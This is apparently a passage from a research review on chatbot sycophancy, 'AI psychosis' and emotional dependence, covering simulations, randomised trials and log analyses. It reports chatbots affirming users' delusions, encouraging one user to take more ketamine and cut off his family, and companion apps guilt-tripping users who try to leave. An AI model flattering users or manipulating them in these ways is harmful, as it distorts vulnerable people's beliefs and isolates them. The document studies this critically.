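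Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99 percent sure of the false view. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It happened significantly more often even when only a tenth of the replies were sycophantic, and in half of the conversations when all of them were. In the model, each report shifts a trusting user's log-odds by about 0.4, so she reaches 99 percent after only twelve more reports for the false view than against it.

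The researchers then simulated two remedies. Restricting the chatbot to true statements made spirals rarer but did not prevent them, because it could still select which truths to mention. Warning the simulated user that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. She could see through a chatbot that flattered her nearly all the time, but one that did so in 10 to 50 percent of its replies still misled her more often than an impartial one. This casts doubt on whether the disclosure rules in Colorado and the EU would prevent spirals, since they require much less than a warning about sycophancy. The simulation shows that spirals are possible, but it does not show that they are common.

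Batista and Griffiths derived a related result about average belief across a large group. If a chatbot offers evidence that fits what each user already thinks, some users become surer of one view and others of its opposite. These changes cancel out, so the average stays the same. A survey that reported only the average would miss the effect, even if many people had become unreasonably certain.

### What happens in a single conversation

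Batista and Griffiths tested their theory on 557 people with a number puzzle. Participants saw the sequence 2-4-6 and had to guess the rule, which was that all three numbers are even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess and their confidence in it, and an AI system gave them new sequences. Someone who guessed "numbers that go up by two" and was then shown 8-10-12 would feel confirmed, although that sequence also fits the true rule.

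Of the people who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9 percent found the rule, and their confidence rose by an average of 5.4 points out of 100. Among those who saw random sequences of even numbers, 29.5 percent found it, and confidence fell by an average of 56.8 points. People did about as badly with the ordinary chatbot as with one the researchers had instructed to confirm their guesses. The puzzle was abstract, though, and nothing depended on the answer.

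In a study closer to the conversations that worry regulators, Cheng and colleagues asked 800 people to recall a real conflict from their own lives and discuss it for eight turns with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about one point more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. One possible reason, based on an exploratory analysis in the paper's 2025 preprint, is that the sycophantic model was less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view.

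In another of their experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dilemma and read a reply to it. Some were told that a person wrote the reply and others that AI did, but the label made no significant difference to how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. This is direct evidence that telling people they are talking to a machine does little to protect their judgment.

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Conlon and Schwardmann. They gave each of 1,500 people ten problems picked at random from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, and some then talked to a chatbot before deciding. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63 percent more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet among people who had leaned in opposite directions, those who talked to the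 chatbot ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who did not. In a separate survey, 82 percent of 249 researchers had predicted that the chatbot would push people further apart.

Conlon and Schwardmann think people got useful information from the chatbot's advice and corrected for its flattery. On problems with a right answer, the chatbot made people somewhat more accurate. The more sycophantic version brought people's views together less, but it did not leave them further apart than having no chatbot.

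These results are compatible with Cheng's, because Cheng and colleagues compared a sycophantic chatbot with a better one, whereas Conlon and Schwardmann compared one with no chatbot. A flattering adviser can be worse than an honest one and still better than none. The comparison also matters in law. The first helps a family suing over a defective design, because they can point to a safer alternative. A regulator arguing that chatbots leave the public with worse judgment would need the second, where the evidence so far points the other way. However, a woman brooding about her coworkers may be much less able to correct for flattery than someone dividing up an imaginary investment.

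Agreement is also only one way a chatbot can change minds. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people talk aloud with a language model about the merits of feminism. Nearly all the conversations contained sycophancy, which affected how people experienced the conversation but was not associated with changes of opinion. Even the version of the model with no assigned position shifted opinions in favor of feminism, which agreement alone would not explain.

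### Whether the effect builds up

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) provides some of the best evidence that repeated exposure can gradually change people's judgment. Its experiments involved 1,401 people in total. In the first, 50 participants judged whether groups of faces were more sad or more happy. They called 53 percent of the groups sad, although only half were. An algorithm trained on their answers exaggerated this bias and called 65 percent sad.

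New participants then judged 300 groups, answering each time before they saw the algorithm's answer. They called 51 percent of the groups sad at first and 61 percent by the end. Because they answered first, they must have learned the bias rather than copied the algorithm's answers. Participants who saw answers they knew came from other people showed no such drift.

In a second task, participants estimated how many dots on a screen were moving to the right. A biased algorithm made them more biased, while an accurate one made them more accurate. They underestimated how much the biased algorithm had influenced them. If chatbot users are similarly unaware, asking them whether a chatbot has changed their views will not tell us much. But these algorithms did not converse, and they influenced people by disagreeing with them. The experiments support the idea of slow, unnoticed influence but do not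 show that flattery produces it.

Most experiments with chatbots stop too early to show whether a changed belief lasts. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of manipulative chatbots with 1,035 participants, measured beliefs only right after the conversation and leaves to future research whether the changes persist over days or weeks.

Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none at all. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. People with the sycophantic chatbot stayed about as certain of their views or became slightly less certain, and their certainty was not significantly different from that of people with the neutral chatbot. If agreement accumulated as in the log-odds example, their certainty should have risen steadily. Their sense that the chatbot understood them did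 grow.

This is the closest test of the spiral so far, and it is evidence against a strong version in which anyone who talks to an agreeable chatbot grows more certain each week. It does not rule out a spiral in someone fixated on one idea. Participants could choose from 16 topics, so many probably did not keep returning to the same belief. The chatbot also remembered nothing from earlier sessions, and three weeks is short compared with the months described in lawsuits.

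### Reported delusions and "technological folie à deux"

In psychiatry, a delusion is a fixed belief that does not change when evidence conflicts with it. Since 2025, journalists and doctors have described people who developed delusions while using chatbots intensively. They often call this "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, a review of the idea, describes a typical course. A person starts with practical tasks and moves on to personal questions, the chatbot affirms an unusual idea, and the person gradually loses touch with what other people regard as real.

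Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, fits this description. Chandra and colleagues recount that he began using a chatbot for office work in early 2025 and within weeks came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. He took more ketamine and cut ties with his family on the chatbot's advice. The Human Line Project, a support organization, had collected almost 300 reports of such spirals by early 2026.

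Doctors have also begun to publish cases. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, cite a review of psychiatrists' notes that found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Aquilina (2026), in *Digital Echo Chambers*, describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents took her to an emergency department with delusions and hallucinations. They found thousands of messages with a chatbot on her phone, going back three months. The chatbot had falsely told her that someone she liked returned her feelings, and had suggested that she had supernatural powers.

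In the best-known explanation, Dohnány and colleagues propose that a person and a chatbot can develop something similar to *folie à deux*, an old psychiatric diagnosis in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The person expresses a suspicion, the chatbot affirms it, and the person becomes more confident and states it more strongly. The chatbot generates its next reply from text that now includes the stronger statement, so that reply tends to be stronger too. The person may also grow more attached to the chatbot and see less of anyone who would disagree.

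Dohnány and colleagues tested part of their account by having one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a worried employee and another play the chatbot, in 300 conversations of ten turns. Paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is evidence about how the model behaves, but no humans took part, so it cannot show that people respond the same way. The researchers acknowledge this and call many aspects of their account speculative. They expect the risk to be greatest for people who already have a mental illness, some of whom form firm beliefs on little evidence. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, likewise propose that delusions arise when a user's existing vulnerability combines with a chatbot's sycophancy and false statements.

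### Psychiatric objections

*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the comparison with *folie à deux*, classically diagnosed when a psychotic person passes a delusion to someone who is not psychotic. A chatbot cannot be psychotic, and the main diagnostic manuals no longer list the condition as a separate category. Dohnány and colleagues had already said that they were not attributing real beliefs to chatbots, so this is mostly an objection to the name. The paper's more serious point is that, without systematic research, nobody knows what illness most of the people in the reported cases had.

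Many of these people had other possible reasons for becoming ill. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his thirties whose psychosis they attribute to drugs. The girl in Aquilina's report had a fever, confusion and total insomnia, which can all accompany physical illness. Torres was taking ketamine, which can distort perception. Illness may also cause heavy chatbot use, because a person entering a manic episode may stay up all night writing to a chatbot. The chat log would then show conversations growing longer as beliefs grew stranger, even if the illness was causing both.

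Delusions have also long drawn on the technology of their time. Moore and colleagues mention a 1919 paper on patients who believed a machine was controlling them through invisible wires. Without chatbots, some people who now believe a chatbot has chosen them for a mission might have believed the mission came from a radio.

Cases are hard to count because of how they come to light. Moore and colleagues studied 19 people who said chatbots had harmed them, many of them from a support group, and left out logs that showed no sign of delusion. This is a reasonable way to learn what such conversations look like, but not how common they are. Some published collections are even less useful for counting. In *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, one numbered "case" is an expert commentary and another is a literature review.

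With so many people using chatbots, many would develop psychosis even if chatbots never caused it. Suppose 20 in every 100,000 people develop psychosis each year for unrelated reasons. Among a billion users, that would be 200,000 people a year, many of them with long chat logs. Three hundred reports could all be coincidences, or they could be a small fraction of the people chatbots have harmed. As with deaths by suicide, collecting more cases would not show which explanation is right.

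These objections weaken the claim that chatbots cause psychosis in healthy people much more than the claim that chatbots can make an existing illness worse. Shah and Morrin had excerpts from their patient's conversations, in which the chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. This could have delayed his treatment regardless of what caused his illness. *DelusionEval* (2026) reports that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of delusional spirals, so the danger did not end with GPT-4o. A company that serves a billion people can expect some of them to be psychotic, and it doesn't have to wait for researchers to settle what causes the illness before training its model not to encourage their delusions.

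### When a changed belief counts as harm

Changing someone's mind is often good. Forty replies might gradually persuade a man with chest pains to see a doctor, with small changes adding up as they did for the woman and her coworkers. *Just the Facts* (2026) examines how conversations with AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories by answering people's claims with reasons and evidence. A rule against gradual belief change would prohibit these conversations along with the harmful ones.

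A regulator could instead count a change in belief as harmful only if the new belief is false. This works for some delusions, but, as with a duty to challenge false beliefs, the regulator would have to judge even whether a woman's coworkers dislike her.

A better test is whether the chatbot's answer depends on the evidence or on what the user wants to hear. An evaluator can check this without knowing the truth. The woman could tell the chatbot that her coworkers are plotting against her, and a second user could describe the same events but say that she is probably imagining things. If the chatbot agrees with both, neither can learn anything from its agreement. Conlon and Schwardmann did something similar by sending models paired messages that leaned in opposite directions. A company could run such a test before every release, and it might well have caught the April 2025 update.

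The test would not detect a chatbot that pushes everyone toward the same view, as may have happened in the conversations about feminism. It also identifies a fault in the chatbot rather than an injury to a person. Most flattery does little damage, and a man whose chatbot overpraises his poetry has not suffered in any way the law should address. A claim of harm also requires that something went wrong in the person's life, such as a resignation, a broken friendship, a refusal of treatment or serious distress. The woman would have a strong complaint if the chatbot would have agreed with whatever she said and she quit her job because she believed the chatbot.

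## Controlled trials of emotional dependence

People usually come to depend on a chatbot gradually, so researchers have studied dependence with trials that last for weeks. In randomized trials, researchers randomly assign people to different chatbots, so the groups should be similar at the start and any later difference is probably due to the chatbot. The trials so far show that a chatbot designed to seek a relationship makes people more attached to it. One very large trial also found that daily personal conversations with AI made people lonelier. However, most of the trials lasted a month or less, and none was large enough to measure the risk of rare crises like Adam Raine's.

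### The MIT and OpenAI trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial that the MIT Media Lab ran with OpenAI. 981 adults in the United States talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They used GPT-4o, the same model Adam had used.

Participants were randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined three ways of talking to ChatGPT with three kinds of topic. They typed to the ordinary version, spoke to a version with a neutral, professional voice, or spoke to one with an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. Some could discuss anything they liked, while others received a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were most grateful for, or impersonal, such as how historical events shaped modern technology.

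The researchers measured four outcomes every week:

| Outcome | Scale | Range | Average at first measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | UCLA Loneliness Scale, 8 items | 1 to 4 | 2.22 |
| Socializing with people | Lubben Social Network Scale, 6 items | 0 to 5 | 3.23 |
| Emotional dependence | "Craving" items from the Affective Dependence Scale | 1 to 5 | 1.45 |
| Problematic use | Problematic ChatGPT Use Scale | 1 to 5 | 1.20 |

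The researchers adapted the craving items from a scale about relationships between people. The items cover distress at being separated from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use that disrupts other parts of a person's life. Participants first answered questions about craving and problematic use after a week with the chatbot, when most scored near the bottom of the scales.

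The differences between the groups were small. Among people who used ChatGPT for the same amount of time, those with the engaging voice scored 0.11 points lower on dependence and 0.03 points lower on loneliness than those who typed. The neutral voice had similar effects. People assigned personal topics were 0.03 points lonelier than those who could discuss anything, but 0.06 points less dependent. These results count against the simple idea that a more humanlike voice or more personal topics will make people dependent.

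The researchers adjusted for how long people talked, which weakens the comparison between the randomly assigned groups because the assignment itself affected talking time. The engaging-voice groups averaged 6.16 minutes a day and the text groups 4.35. If an appealing voice makes people dependent by keeping them talking, adjusting for time removes part of the voice's effect.

Across all nine groups, people became slightly less lonely over the four weeks and socialized slightly less. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. Fang and colleagues point out that holidays or the season could have caused them.

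### Why time spent does not show cause

Participants who spent more time with ChatGPT each day finished the trial lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, with more signs of problematic use. For each standard deviation of extra daily time, dependence was 0.10 points higher and loneliness 0.03 points higher, after adjustment for starting scores. But participants chose how long to talk rather than being assigned to heavy or light use, and their averages ranged from one minute a day to almost 28.

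Suppose two men have the same loneliness score on the first day. In the second week, one man's girlfriend leaves him. He starts talking to ChatGPT for half an hour every night, and by the end of the month he is much lonelier than the other man. The breakup caused both his loneliness and his heavy use. Adjusting for starting scores does not account for the breakup, because the two men had the same score before it happened. The chatbot may have made him lonelier too, but heavy use and loneliness would be correlated either way.

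OpenAI describes the links with extended use as "correlations, while not causal", and MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness* reports a similar warning from Fang. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries, which suggested that lonely people seek companionship from chatbots and that this may in turn make them lonelier.

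The same problem affects Fang and colleagues' finding that the advantages of voice disappeared among heavy users, since participants chose how much to use the chatbot. To learn how time spent affects people, researchers would have to randomize it, for example by limiting one group to ten minutes a day and asking another to talk for an hour. Until someone does that, the trial only weakly supports a legal limit on hours of use.

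### Trials of relationship-seeking models

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, randomized the chatbot's manner much more precisely. They used a steering vector, a set of numbers added to a model's internal calculations to push its behavior in one direction. They made five versions of the same open model by multiplying the vector by −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. The warmest joked, simulated emotions, claimed to have had experiences and disclosed more about itself as the relationship developed. The coldest was formal and impersonal. Participants could not talk the model out of its assigned manner, whereas they often can when a written instruction sets it.

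In the main trial, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom signed up to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Random assignment also determined whether they discussed emotional matters or government policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. In a separate trial, 1,506 people had a single conversation and, about a month later, answered questions again.

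The relationship-seeking versions made people more attached than the relationship-avoiding versions did. On scales from 0 to 100, users of the relationship-seeking versions scored about 6 points higher on sadness that the week's conversations were over, 10 points higher on feeling understood, and 6 points higher on how likely they were to seek AI companionship in future.

Attachment peaked at a dose of 0.5, and the warmest version put some people off. When Kirk and colleagues scored 100 commercial and open models on the same behavior, the median model released in 2025 corresponded to a dose of 0.28. A company might therefore increase attachment by making such a model somewhat warmer, but might reduce it by making the model gushing.

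Repeated exposure also mattered. A single conversation with a relationship-seeking model had no detectable effect on people's interest in AI companionship a month later. At the end of each trial, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the model, and 44 percent of those in the four-week trial did. Their odds were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once. This comparison is weaker than the others because participants were not randomly assigned to one trial or the other.

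Memory made little difference, although people clearly noticed it. Relationship-seeking models without memory still seemed more personalized than relationship-avoiding ones. This is a reason to doubt that the EU KIDS Act's restriction on reusing minors' earlier conversations would by itself do much to prevent attachment, though Kirk and colleagues studied only adults.

The steering vector affected sycophancy as well as warmth. In separate tests, sycophancy rose from 37 percent at a dose of −1.5 to 89 percent at 1.5, a slightly wider range of doses than the trials used. Some of the extra attachment may therefore have come from the model agreeing with users.

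Even so, the trial could support a claim of defective design, since users found the warmer and colder versions about equally helpful. It is also relevant to laws like Colorado's and the proposed EU rules for children, which target simulated emotion and relationships. A regulator could reasonably conclude from the trial that these features increase attachment in adults, but it does not show how much stronger or weaker the effect would be in a 15-year-old.

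### Wanting, liking and benefiting

Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking an experience from wanting more of it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes long after he has stopped enjoying them. Whether the experience benefits the person is separate from both, so a chatbot could score well on any one of the three and badly on the others.

In the four-week trial, liking and wanting diverged. At the first session, people found relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than relationship-avoiding ones, but by the twentieth session the gap had shrunk to 4 points. People also felt less understood over time, especially by the relationship-seeking models. Yet their sadness at the end of each week's conversations increased, mostly in the last week, when they were about to lose daily access.

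People also gained little from the relationship-seeking models, which improved mood during a conversation slightly more than the others did, but this effect faded over the month. The researchers found no difference in emotional health (including depression and anxiety) or social health (including loneliness). People who discussed emotional matters ended up with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed policy, but a comparison with the single-conversation trial suggests this may be because the policy discussions helped, not because the emotional ones did harm.

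About 23 percent of participants wanted the model more while liking it less, a pattern that Kirk and colleagues call a signal of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one more person would show this pattern. If the conversations were also emotional, the number would fall to 11. Epidemiologists call such a figure the "number needed to harm", but that name is too strong here because the pattern describes the direction of people's ratings, and many who fitted it may have been perfectly well.

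*AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which participants said whether they wanted to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one. People rated AI support as better than human support only if they had asked for AI. But talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, even those who had wanted a human.

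Shi and colleagues also reanalyzed the MIT and OpenAI trial. Participants given daily personal topics came to prefer AI more, and people less, for discussing personal matters, even though they had scored slightly lower on emotional dependence. The man in the earlier examples could likewise lose interest in confiding in his brother without craving the chatbot.

A large French experiment shows most clearly that people can like conversations that leave them worse off. For *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) asked half of their participants to have at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool for 28 days, while the others carried on as usual. The AI group became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood, and ate dinner alone more often. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that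 the experiment involved 12,365 people and that the AI group rated the conversations as pleasant. A company that judged its product by such ratings would have seen no problem, much as OpenAI saw none in its test of the sycophantic update.

The researchers had published their plan in advance, in *Generative AI Use and Well-Being* (2026). It gave reasons to expect both benefits and harms, so they did not invent an explanation to fit the result. For example, AI conversations might encourage people to dwell on their problems or replace time with other people. The plan also called for enough participants to detect a difference of about 0.06 standard deviations, which is very small. In a trial that size, a statistically clear effect may make little difference to the average person.

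Another problem is that the control group had no new daily task, so the harm might have come from thinking about personal worries every day rather than from AI. A third group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary could have distinguished between these two causes.

### Trials that found chatbots helped

Other experiments found that chatbots relieve loneliness. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues argued that earlier research, mostly interviews with existing users, could not separate a companion's effects from differences in who chose to use one, so they ran experiments. According to Knowledge at Wharton, people felt significantly less lonely after 15 minutes with a friendly, empathetic chatbot, an improvement similar to that from talking to a person. A helpful chatbot without empathy had a smaller effect, and a deliberately useless one had none. People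 who talked to the friendly chatbot every day for a week also felt less lonely. The Stanford Social Innovation Review adds that the companion did better than YouTube, video games and social media.

Some benefits may last longer. PsyPost's *Interaction with the Replika social chatbot can alleviate loneliness, study finds* describes a study in which people who used the companion app Replika were less lonely and less socially anxious than a control group after one, three and five months.

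But supportive chatbots do not always beat simple alternatives. UBC Psychology's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* reports a trial with 296 first-semester university students. Every day for two weeks, one group texted a randomly chosen student, another talked to a supportive chatbot, and a third wrote one sentence in a journal. Only the students who texted another student became less lonely, and the chatbot was no more effective than the journal.

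In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) instead assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. Those with the longer break became less lonely, met more people in person and spent more time socializing. They were still less lonely two weeks after they resumed using AI.

Most of these people used AI mainly for work and other practical tasks. During the break, they asked other people for help they would otherwise have got from AI. A man who asks a chatbot how to fix his sink may miss a conversation with his neighbor, even if he has no emotional attachment to the chatbot. Laws on companion chatbots would not address this loss of contact. Zhao and colleagues' participants were willing to give up AI for two weeks, so the trial may have attracted few of the people who would find that hardest.

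Much of the apparent disagreement comes from differences in timing and in what each trial compared the chatbot with:

| Trial | Length | Comparison | Loneliness |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues | 15 minutes to one week | Other activities, including talking to a person | Lower after a chat with a companion |
| UBC Psychology | Two weeks | Texting a student, or a journal | Lower only after texting a student |
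| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks | A one-day break from AI | Lower after a two-week break |
| Fréget and colleagues | Four weeks | Carrying on as usual | Higher with daily AI conversations |
| Kirk and colleagues | Four weeks | A relationship-avoiding model | No clear difference in social health |

A conversation with a chatbot can cheer up a lonely man for an evening and still leave him lonelier by the end of the month if it replaces dinner with a friend. The same conversation may help someone who would otherwise have watched videos alone. For this reason, an average effect of chatbots on loneliness would not be very informative. A ban would take away some people's relief. A company that advertises its companion chatbot as a cure for loneliness would need longer trials to support the claim.

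### What the dependence scales leave out

The craving items in the MIT and OpenAI trial measure distress and need but not neglect of other relationships, so someone who has calmly replaced their friends with a chatbot could score low. Their answers about socializing might reveal the change, but only if researchers examined the two scores together.

Kirk and colleagues measured separation distress with a single statement, "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week." People can feel similar sadness when a television series they enjoy ends. Participants were also earning £12 an hour, so some may have been sad to lose the work. That could explain some of the increase in the last week, but not why relationship-seeking models caused more sadness than the others, since everyone earned the same rate.

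Habit is also a poor measure of dependence. A regulator who treated daily return as proof of dependence could rate word games as a greater concern than companion chatbots. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) followed 183 people who either talked to a companion chatbot or played word games every day for 21 days. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a follow-up four weeks later found that the word games were more habit-forming.

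In *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, Dolan (2026) describes a review of 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots. The reviewers accepted that these bonds can be meaningful but found the studies did not establish true psychological attachment or a distinct behavioral addiction. A law can still address distress or isolation without calling it an addiction, but a score slightly above average on one of these scales does not show that a person is being harmed.

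### What 981 people cannot show

Fang and colleagues monitored participants for extreme use and saw none. If none of the 981 participants had a severe crisis either, such as a suicide attempt, that would be reassuring about common harms but would be little evidence about rare ones.

If each person has a probability *p* of a severe crisis during the trial, the chance that none of the 981 has one is (1 − *p*)⁹⁸¹. Setting this equal to 5 percent and solving for *p* gives the highest rate that the trial could not rule out with 95 percent confidence, which is about 3/981, or 0.3 percent. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three. After no events among *n* people, the upper limit is roughly 3/*n*.

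For a service with 800 million users, 0.3 percent is about 2.4 million people. This is an upper limit, and the true number could be far lower or even zero. This limit applies only if the participants resemble other users and use the chatbot in the same way. The participants talked to it for about five minutes a day, far less than the hours that the Raines say Adam spent.

Larger trials would help only up to a point. If a severe event happened to one person in 100,000, a trial would need about 300,000 people to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. Showing that a chatbot had caused it would be much harder, since such events also happen to people who do not use chatbots. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting an increase from one case in 100,000 to two, researchers would need more than two million people in each group. A trial of a thousand people with no severe events is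 therefore far too small for a company to cite as proof that its chatbot does not contribute to suicide.

### Dropout, ethics and changing models

The people who finish a trial may differ from those who leave. Fang and colleagues enrolled 2,539 people, but 61 percent of them are missing from the final sample of 981. The researchers excluded people who missed three daily tasks in a row, sent very few messages or did not return surveys on time. Those rules would remove people who became too depressed to continue as well as people who got bored. Kirk and colleagues kept 91 percent of the people who began their four-week trial.

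Dropout becomes harder to avoid as studies get longer. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who had used chatbots more intensively at the start tended, a year later, to confide in them more and use them more for companionship. Sustained use was associated with slightly lower well-being, and less in-person time with others explained most of the link. The analysis of use adjusted for dropout, but any such adjustment relies on assumptions about the people who did not return.

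This was not a randomized trial, so it has the same problem as the correlation with daily time. The researchers also measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so they could not tell whether people withdrew because they were using the chatbot or used it because they had withdrawn. Monthly surveys would give a better idea of which came first.

Researchers cannot ethically assign suicidal teenagers at random to a chatbot designed to make them attached. Fang and colleagues recruited only adults and gave them information about mental health support after every survey. Kirk and colleagues added a button that ended a conversation and alerted the researchers, and they debriefed participants every week. These precautions were right, but they made the trials safer than ordinary use, so the results may understate the risk to a child who talks to a chatbot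 alone.

Chatbots also change while researchers study them. Zhang and colleagues collected data between September 2024 and May 2026, during which OpenAI released and withdrew the sycophantic ChatGPT update. A study that records only "uses ChatGPT" would count quite different models as the same treatment. Kirk and colleagues avoided this by using an open model they could keep fixed, although it was much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Researchers who study commercial products should at least record which version each person used and when.

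### Designs that could answer more

Withdrawal periods like the one Zhao and colleagues used could test dependence directly by showing whether people become distressed without a chatbot and whether they return to their friends. But a sudden break could hurt the people who depend most on the chatbot. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), a study of how users respond when AI companions change or become unavailable, notes that the effects may vary with the user and the kind of disruption. For heavy users, a gradual reduction with professional support would be safer than suddenly cutting off access.

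Companies could estimate how a new feature affects users by releasing it in stages. Suppose a company gives a new memory feature to a random half of consenting adult users in January and to the rest in April. By April, average loneliness has risen by 0.05 points among those who got the feature in January and by 0.02 among those still waiting for it. The feature's estimated effect is the difference, 0.03 points. Winter and any other model updates affect both halves equally, so they cannot explain the difference.

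OpenAI's A/B test of the April 2025 update had this basic structure. A longer version could also measure loneliness, time with friends and distress when the service is unavailable. Making people wait is easier to justify than withdrawal because they lose nothing they already had. But it would be wrong to delay a safeguard already known to prevent serious harm just to measure its effect.

To study rare crises, researchers need cohorts, which are large groups of people followed for years. With participants' consent, researchers could link their chatbot use to their medical records, which would also show what happened to people who stopped answering surveys. Chatbot use would not be randomly assigned, but with hundreds of thousands of participants, researchers could compare people who had similar medical histories but used chatbots differently. They would also need accurate records of chatbot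 use, most of which only the companies hold.

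## Studies of real conversations

Trial participants know they are being studied, whereas companies hold records of what hundreds of millions of people write to chatbots for their own reasons, including during crises too rare for a trial to capture. Signs of delusion, severe dependence or suicidal intent are rare in these records, but chatbots are so widely used that these signs still appear in the conversations of a great many people. The published analyses cover only a single conversation or a single week, so they show much less about how people change over months.

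### Evidence from outside the companies

Researchers without access to company records first relied on what users chose to share. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024) drew on 10,371 examples of harmful behavior by the companion app Replika, taken from users' posts and conversations. The researchers read 2,000 excerpts to develop categories of harm. Their first set focused on bad outcomes and missed problems specific to relationships, such as manipulation, sexual harassment and infidelity. Their revised set had 12 categories of harmful behavior. They also recorded whether the user or the chatbot had started the exchange, and whether the chatbot took part in the harm directly or only encouraged it.

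The taxonomy was a useful list of what can go wrong, but it could not show how often it does, because people tend to post conversations that shock or amuse them and nobody knows how many ordinary ones they left out.

De Freitas and colleagues, whose experiments found that companions relieve loneliness, collected examples of manipulation more systematically for *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025). They had a GPT model play a user on companion apps, including Character.AI, Talkie and PolyBuzz. After the chatbot had replied four times, the simulated user said goodbye, for example with "I think I'll log off now." The researchers gathered 1,200 replies, 200 from each app, and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Some chatbots implied that the user was hurting them by leaving. Others pressed the user to answer questions, or carried on as if the user had not said goodbye.

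These replies came from real apps, but no real users received them, so they cannot show whether such tactics make people dependent. They are still useful to lawmakers, because a goodbye is one of the few moments in an open-ended conversation that an inspector can easily identify. Inspectors could enforce a rule against pleading with departing users without measuring dependence, but the rule would not address whatever had made those users reluctant to leave.

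### How a company analyzes its own logs

Anthropic studies conversations with its chatbot, Claude, using a tool called Anthropic Insights, formerly Clio. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) explains the process. Claude answers a fixed set of questions about each conversation in a sample. The tool counts the answers to multiple-choice questions. For open-ended questions, Claude writes short answers, the tool groups similar ones into clusters, and Claude describes each cluster. Researchers see the counts and descriptions but not the conversations.

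*CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such reports, describes the safeguards. Claude has instructions to leave identifying details out of its answers. The tool drops small clusters, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations, and a language model grades each remaining description for privacy. *Clio* (2024), the paper that introduced the tool, acknowledges that personal details could still remain in the results if several safeguards fail in the same way. In 2026, Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from a set of published results, and they could not.

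Researchers check the model's judgments by comparing them with a person's. That person has to read real conversations, so privacy rules tend to limit how many they can check.

### The disempowerment study

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. It defines a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not truly their own, or their actions conflict with their values.

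Anthropic's summary of the study gives the example of a user who asks whether her partner is manipulative. Claude could distort her beliefs by agreeing without question. It could distort her value judgments by telling her to put self-protection ahead of communication, if that is not her own priority. It could distort her actions by drafting an angry message that she sends and later regrets.

A transcript seldom shows what a person values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured "disempowerment potential", meaning that a conversation could lead to one of these distortions. They compare it to the position of a doctor, who has the potential to disempower a patient even when behaving perfectly, because the doctor controls the patient's access to medicine and much of what she understands about her illness. A flagged conversation may therefore not be harmful, and a man who asks Claude to word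 a breakup message may be happy with the result.

A small model first screened out conversations with little relevance, such as requests for code, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each type of potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, failing to correct a wrong statistic counted as mild, validating a questionable belief as moderate, and confirming a delusion as severe.

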